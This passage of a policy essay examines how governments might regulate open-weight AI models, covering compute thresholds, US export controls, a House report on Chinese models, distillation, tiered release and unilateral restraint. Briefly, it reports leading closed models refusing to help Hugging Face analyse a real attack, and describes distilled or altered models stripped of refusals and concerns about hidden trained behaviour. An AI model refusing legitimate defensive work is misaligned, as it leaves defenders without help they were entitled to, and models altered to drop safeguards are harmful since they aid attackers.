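where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training text. DeepSeek's V3, the model behind its famous R1, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the one in California. A rule based on computing power could therefore have missed the open model that alarmed Washington most in early 2025. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first.

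The Commission can also fine developers and order them to withdraw or recall a model, but an order to recall published weights would remove little more than the official download page.

### Washington's attempts to control weights

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal regulations that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. The Biden administration extended them to the weights of the most advanced closed models in its last week, in January 2025. *The open weight paradox* points out that the rule excluded any model whose weights were public, which left most open-source development outside it. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer could have avoided the requirement by publishing them.

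This exclusion made some sense, since an export licence is meaningless for a file that anyone can download. An essay on software exports in Just Security adds that controls on open models would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users were, and would do little to prevent domestic misuse. The Trump administration began to rescind the rule in May 2025, and in July its AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open models.

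The administration became more willing to intervene in 2026, at first against a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide. It restored them on 1 July. The episode shows that a government has great power over a closed model and may use that power clumsily, but the same letter would have achieved nothing if the weights had been public.

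A framework under a June executive order asks developers to show the government their strongest models before release. It is officially voluntary, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system. The administration has not published the framework, and Conner says it is unclear which models it covers. This uncertainty matters most to developers of open weights, because they cannot withdraw a model after release if they learn they should have submitted it.

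In July the administration threatened to act against Chinese developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it could impose sanctions or add developers to the Entity List. Americans need a licence to supply certain goods to the foreign organisations on that list. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not added any developer to the list over this dispute.

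Listing them might not have stopped the releases. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips, which may slow its next model, but it does not stop the company from publishing a model it has already trained.

A ban on using Chinese models would have more effect, but it would also hurt some defenders. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company wanted to use AI to analyse the attack. Leading closed models refused because the analysis involved real attack code and their safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an intruder. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that usually takes days. Better access to closed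 models could have solved the same problem, but nobody had arranged it in advance.

Brookings, an American think tank, opposes a ban because it thinks bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It also blames American tariffs on Chinese electric cars for higher prices. Uren also mentions a claim by an anonymous source, whom Axios described as close to the administration, that leading laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. One unnamed source is weak evidence, but if the claim is true, it supports the charge of regulatory capture better than most of the evidence critics have offered.

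### The House report of November 2026

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. In findings published on 20 November, they compared the models to Huawei network equipment. Congress had heard warnings about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and the government later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

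The companies' evidence supports part of the comparison. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one, which was embedded in a larger system, would take six months. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so nobody could measure their dependence by what they spent.

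The comparison is misleading in other ways. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Alibaba also cannot switch those copies off. The committees' argument about hidden behaviour is stronger, because ordinary tests may not detect everything a developer has trained into a model.

Their 12 recommendations include building an American open-weight alternative and testing Chinese models systematically. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists two others, an "AI bill of materials" that would tell buyers which models a product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

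These measures would mostly protect Americans who use the models rather than people harmed when others misuse them. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Rules on what American agencies buy would not have affected that attacker.

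MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, argues for treating Chinese models like all others and making safety testing mandatory. An essay in Tech Policy Press similarly calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have a duty to reduce risk. A single standard is fairer than singling out Chinese models and harder to dismiss as protectionism. But it would be hard to enforce against a developer in Beijing, and the government would probably have to act against the American companies that host the model.

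### Distillation

The threats of July 2026 were officially about copying. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. A student with full access to its teacher would learn by minimising

L = −Σ p_T(y) log p_S(y)

where p_T(y) is the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token y, and p_S(y) is the student's. Closed developers rarely reveal all these probabilities. In practice a distiller sends a closed model a huge number of questions, often through many accounts, and then fine-tunes its own model on the written answers. These may include worked reasoning that would be expensive to produce any other way.

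Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, weakens the case for closed models because it can copy some of a model's abilities even while the weights stay secure. It also lets a foreign company copy some of a closed American model's abilities into a model that it publishes. The new model need not learn the original's refusals, since its developer can leave them out of the training data.

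Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of running a sophisticated internal platform to distill American models on a large scale. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries, according to a translation in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken from American models, and cited federal investigators who had found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

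The investigators' findings are good evidence that distillation happened, but it is less clear how much of a model's performance it explains. Uren quotes Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, who did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. Ball's doubt is more credible because OpenAI would benefit if people believed the opposite. Nathan Lambert also thinks the effect is overstated, and expects distillation to matter less as training methods change.

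Developers can make distillation harder. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which some had done to extract the model's reasoning, and strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. But a distiller looks much like a large business customer, since both send many varied requests and pay for the answers. A developer therefore risks losing honest customers if its checks are too strict and helping to train its competitors if they are too loose. Even if protection were perfect, Chinese companies would still have their own researchers and data, and could learn from every open model already available.

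### Whether Beijing will keep allowing releases

On 17 July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged countries to encourage open-source AI. The Atlantic Council took this as a sign that China's lead in open models had become explicit state policy. But Xi then said that AI must remain secure and controllable, and in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks the government has not decided how to balance the two aims.

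China has practical reasons to allow the release of open models. Its models have entered workflows around the world, and Webster thinks their users may buy Chinese cloud services later. Publishing models also brings start-ups attention from investors and recruits, and it lets other companies serve customers whom the start-ups have too few advanced chips to serve while training their next model. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that open models reduce the computing power needed to use AI, so Chinese factories can deploy it widely and collect data that improves it. It argues that American chip controls do little about this advantage.

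*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) interprets this as a strategy of giving away the weights, selling the products around them, and profiting from the dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a Chinese developer may also tighten its licence once a model is popular. That would affect future versions more than the ones people already have.

Beijing has considered stopping the releases. In early July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that the talks covered open and closed models, and that leaking the technology could become a national security offence. Officials were also considering controls on chip technology and training data, according to the OECD's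 *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026).

Their aim was to keep Chinese technology from foreigners, but the effect could be much the same as if they had meant to protect foreigners from it. Anyone abroad can download a file that is public in China, so an export control on an open model amounts to a ban on publishing it.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to such a ban. Chinese platforms identify and monitor their users, so the authorities could probably trace any attempt to organise people with an AI model. He thinks danger to China's own computer systems is a more likely reason, but in August he noted that official tests had put the hacking abilities of Chinese models well behind those of the best American ones. Britain's AI Security Institute has since found Kimi K3.1 Pro comparable to the best closed model of June, so China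 now has less reason to delay a ban. In July, Uren suspected that the golden age of free and highly capable models was ending, but Moonshot was still able to publish K3.1 Pro in October.

Chinese guidance on open models is mild for now. Tse and colleagues cite a national standards committee that wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses.

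### Companies that changed course

Meta, the best-known defender of open release in 2023, has become more selective. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg called open-source AI "the path forward". A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, though the model now also has an open-weight version. Zuckerberg's reasons may have been partly commercial, since Meta was by then spending heavily on AI and had more to gain from selling access to its models.

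OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2, after a delay that it attributed to safety concerns. Özcan and colleagues thought this might set a valuable precedent for testing open models before publication, but noted that the tests followed OpenAI's own rules, without outside oversight. Alibaba published many versions of Qwen but kept its flagship Max models closed for some time.

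These reversals show how little a government can rely on voluntary restraint. A company can adopt a cautious policy one year and drop it the next, and its competitors need not have one. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Within weeks, DeepSeek updated R1, an open-weight model that scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined set of general tests. Those tests did not measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but there was no common standard for comparing the risks of the two models.

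### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues want to replace the choice between open and closed with a tiered system, in which a developer may open a model only as far as it can show is safe. Government institutes such as Britain's would write the standards and set the danger thresholds. A developer would then make a "safety case", a structured argument that supports specific claims with evidence.

Most models would remain open under this system, and existing ones would not automatically have to be withdrawn. If a model crossed a threshold but was valuable to science, only researchers whose credentials had been checked could download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already give access to sensitive records on similar terms. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that does not give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models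 may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

A medical database is an encouraging precedent, but a leaked model could harm anyone, not just the people whose health records are in a database. The sandbox makes leaks less likely, but a small developer may lack the money and staff to run it.

The green, yellow and red zones of Tse and colleagues work in a similar way, with more detail on how to sort the models. An assessor considers four things:

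- **Deployment environment:** where people will use the model, and under what supervision. For open weights, this could be anywhere.
- **Threat source:** who might misuse it. The framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and organisations with resources like the developer's own.
- **Enabling capability:** what the strongest of these could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them, not what the model does as released.
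- **Societal resilience:** how well society can absorb the harm, for example through secure computers and checks on DNA orders.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year and acceptable in two years, after hospitals and water companies have improved their security. This gives governments a way to allow more openness. But no formula exists for combining the four, so the assessor, usually the developer, has to make an overall judgement. Societies also differ in their resilience, while a release reaches all of them on the same day, so a threshold that suits a rich country may leave a poor one exposed.

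Tse and colleagues would also base the amount of scrutiny on how an open model compares with the best closed models. One that surpassed them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far behind would need only light checks. This saves effort, but an open model could qualify for lighter checks just because closed models had improved, even though it was no safer than before.

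Neither proposal can stop a developer that refuses to take part. Z.AI has followed its own scheme with GLM-5.3, which is more than most companies have done, but it could abandon the scheme at any time. A government could make the tiers binding on companies it can regulate, but it would still have to deal with the companies it can't.

### If one country restrains itself

The usual objection to national restrictions, published in Just Security, is that China would not slow down if the United States shut down its own open-weight development. Governments, universities and start-ups that cannot afford closed models would build on Chinese open-weight models instead. On this view, the United States would lose influence and the world would be no safer.

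The effect of one country's restrictions depends on how many developers elsewhere could publish the same model. Suppose five developers can build a certain dangerous model, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of publishing it. The chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. If one country stops its two developers, the chance falls to 1 − 0.7³, or 66 percent. If another country stops two more, it falls to 30 percent.

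In this example, restraint by one country reduces the risk, but each additional developer who holds back reduces it by more than the one before, so the last few reduce it most. Real developers also react to each other. If American competitors left the market, Chinese companies might publish more or might feel less need to, and nobody knows which.

The effect also depends on which models a country restricts. Banning American open-weight models like Amazon's Ergo would remove few dangerous abilities, because people could download the stronger Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best American closed models are several months ahead of any open-weight model. If a developer published the weights of one of these closed models, attackers would gain abilities that no Chinese release had given them. A ban on publishing those weights would be effective even if China did nothing, although the companies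 already keep them private for their own reasons.

Britain has much less influence over the supply of models, since few of the leading developers of open models are British. A British ban on publishing such models would barely change what a criminal in Britain could download.

*International agreement.* An essay in Lawfare rejects the assumption that America cannot regulate AI at home because China will not. China already regulates AI services closely, and its officials have their own reasons to fear a model that can attack computer networks. An agreement on publishing weights would also be unusually easy to check because a public release, unlike a training run, cannot be hidden.

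Such an agreement would still be fragile, because a single breach could undo it permanently and a government could pass off a deliberate release as a leak. So far diplomacy has favoured openness. The Atlantic Council notes that 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai the day before Xi's speech. theCUBE Research reports that the United States signed a pact in China that endorsed open models while officials in Washington were still debating whether to blacklist them. A general limit on open weights would conflict with those commitments, though a narrow agreement to test the most capable models before publication might not.

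A country that delays its own open releases gains at most the months until somebody else publishes an equally capable model. It can do this without anyone else's cooperation, and the extra time is more useful against hacking than against biological attacks. But a delay gains no time if foreign open models are already better.

Governments could act at the points where people get or run models. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and argues that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act. A government can regulate such firms on its own territory wherever the model's developer is based.

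A download site could remove models that somebody has altered to comply with dangerous requests, and ask for identification before releasing the most capable weights. A government could require cloud companies that host open models to watch for abuse, as closed developers do. Webster estimates that the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, which means many users have to go through a host.

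These controls would work best against people with little skill or money. Tse and colleagues report that when someone uploads an altered copy of a model, the original restrictions on its use often disappear from the new page, so a download site would have to search for such copies. Sites in other countries could keep offering whatever an American or British site removed, and people can pass files directly to each other. Someone can also rent processors from a cloud company and load a model privately, and the company may not know which model is running. It could check who its largest customers are, but looking inside their machines would expose private data that many of them chose open weights to protect.
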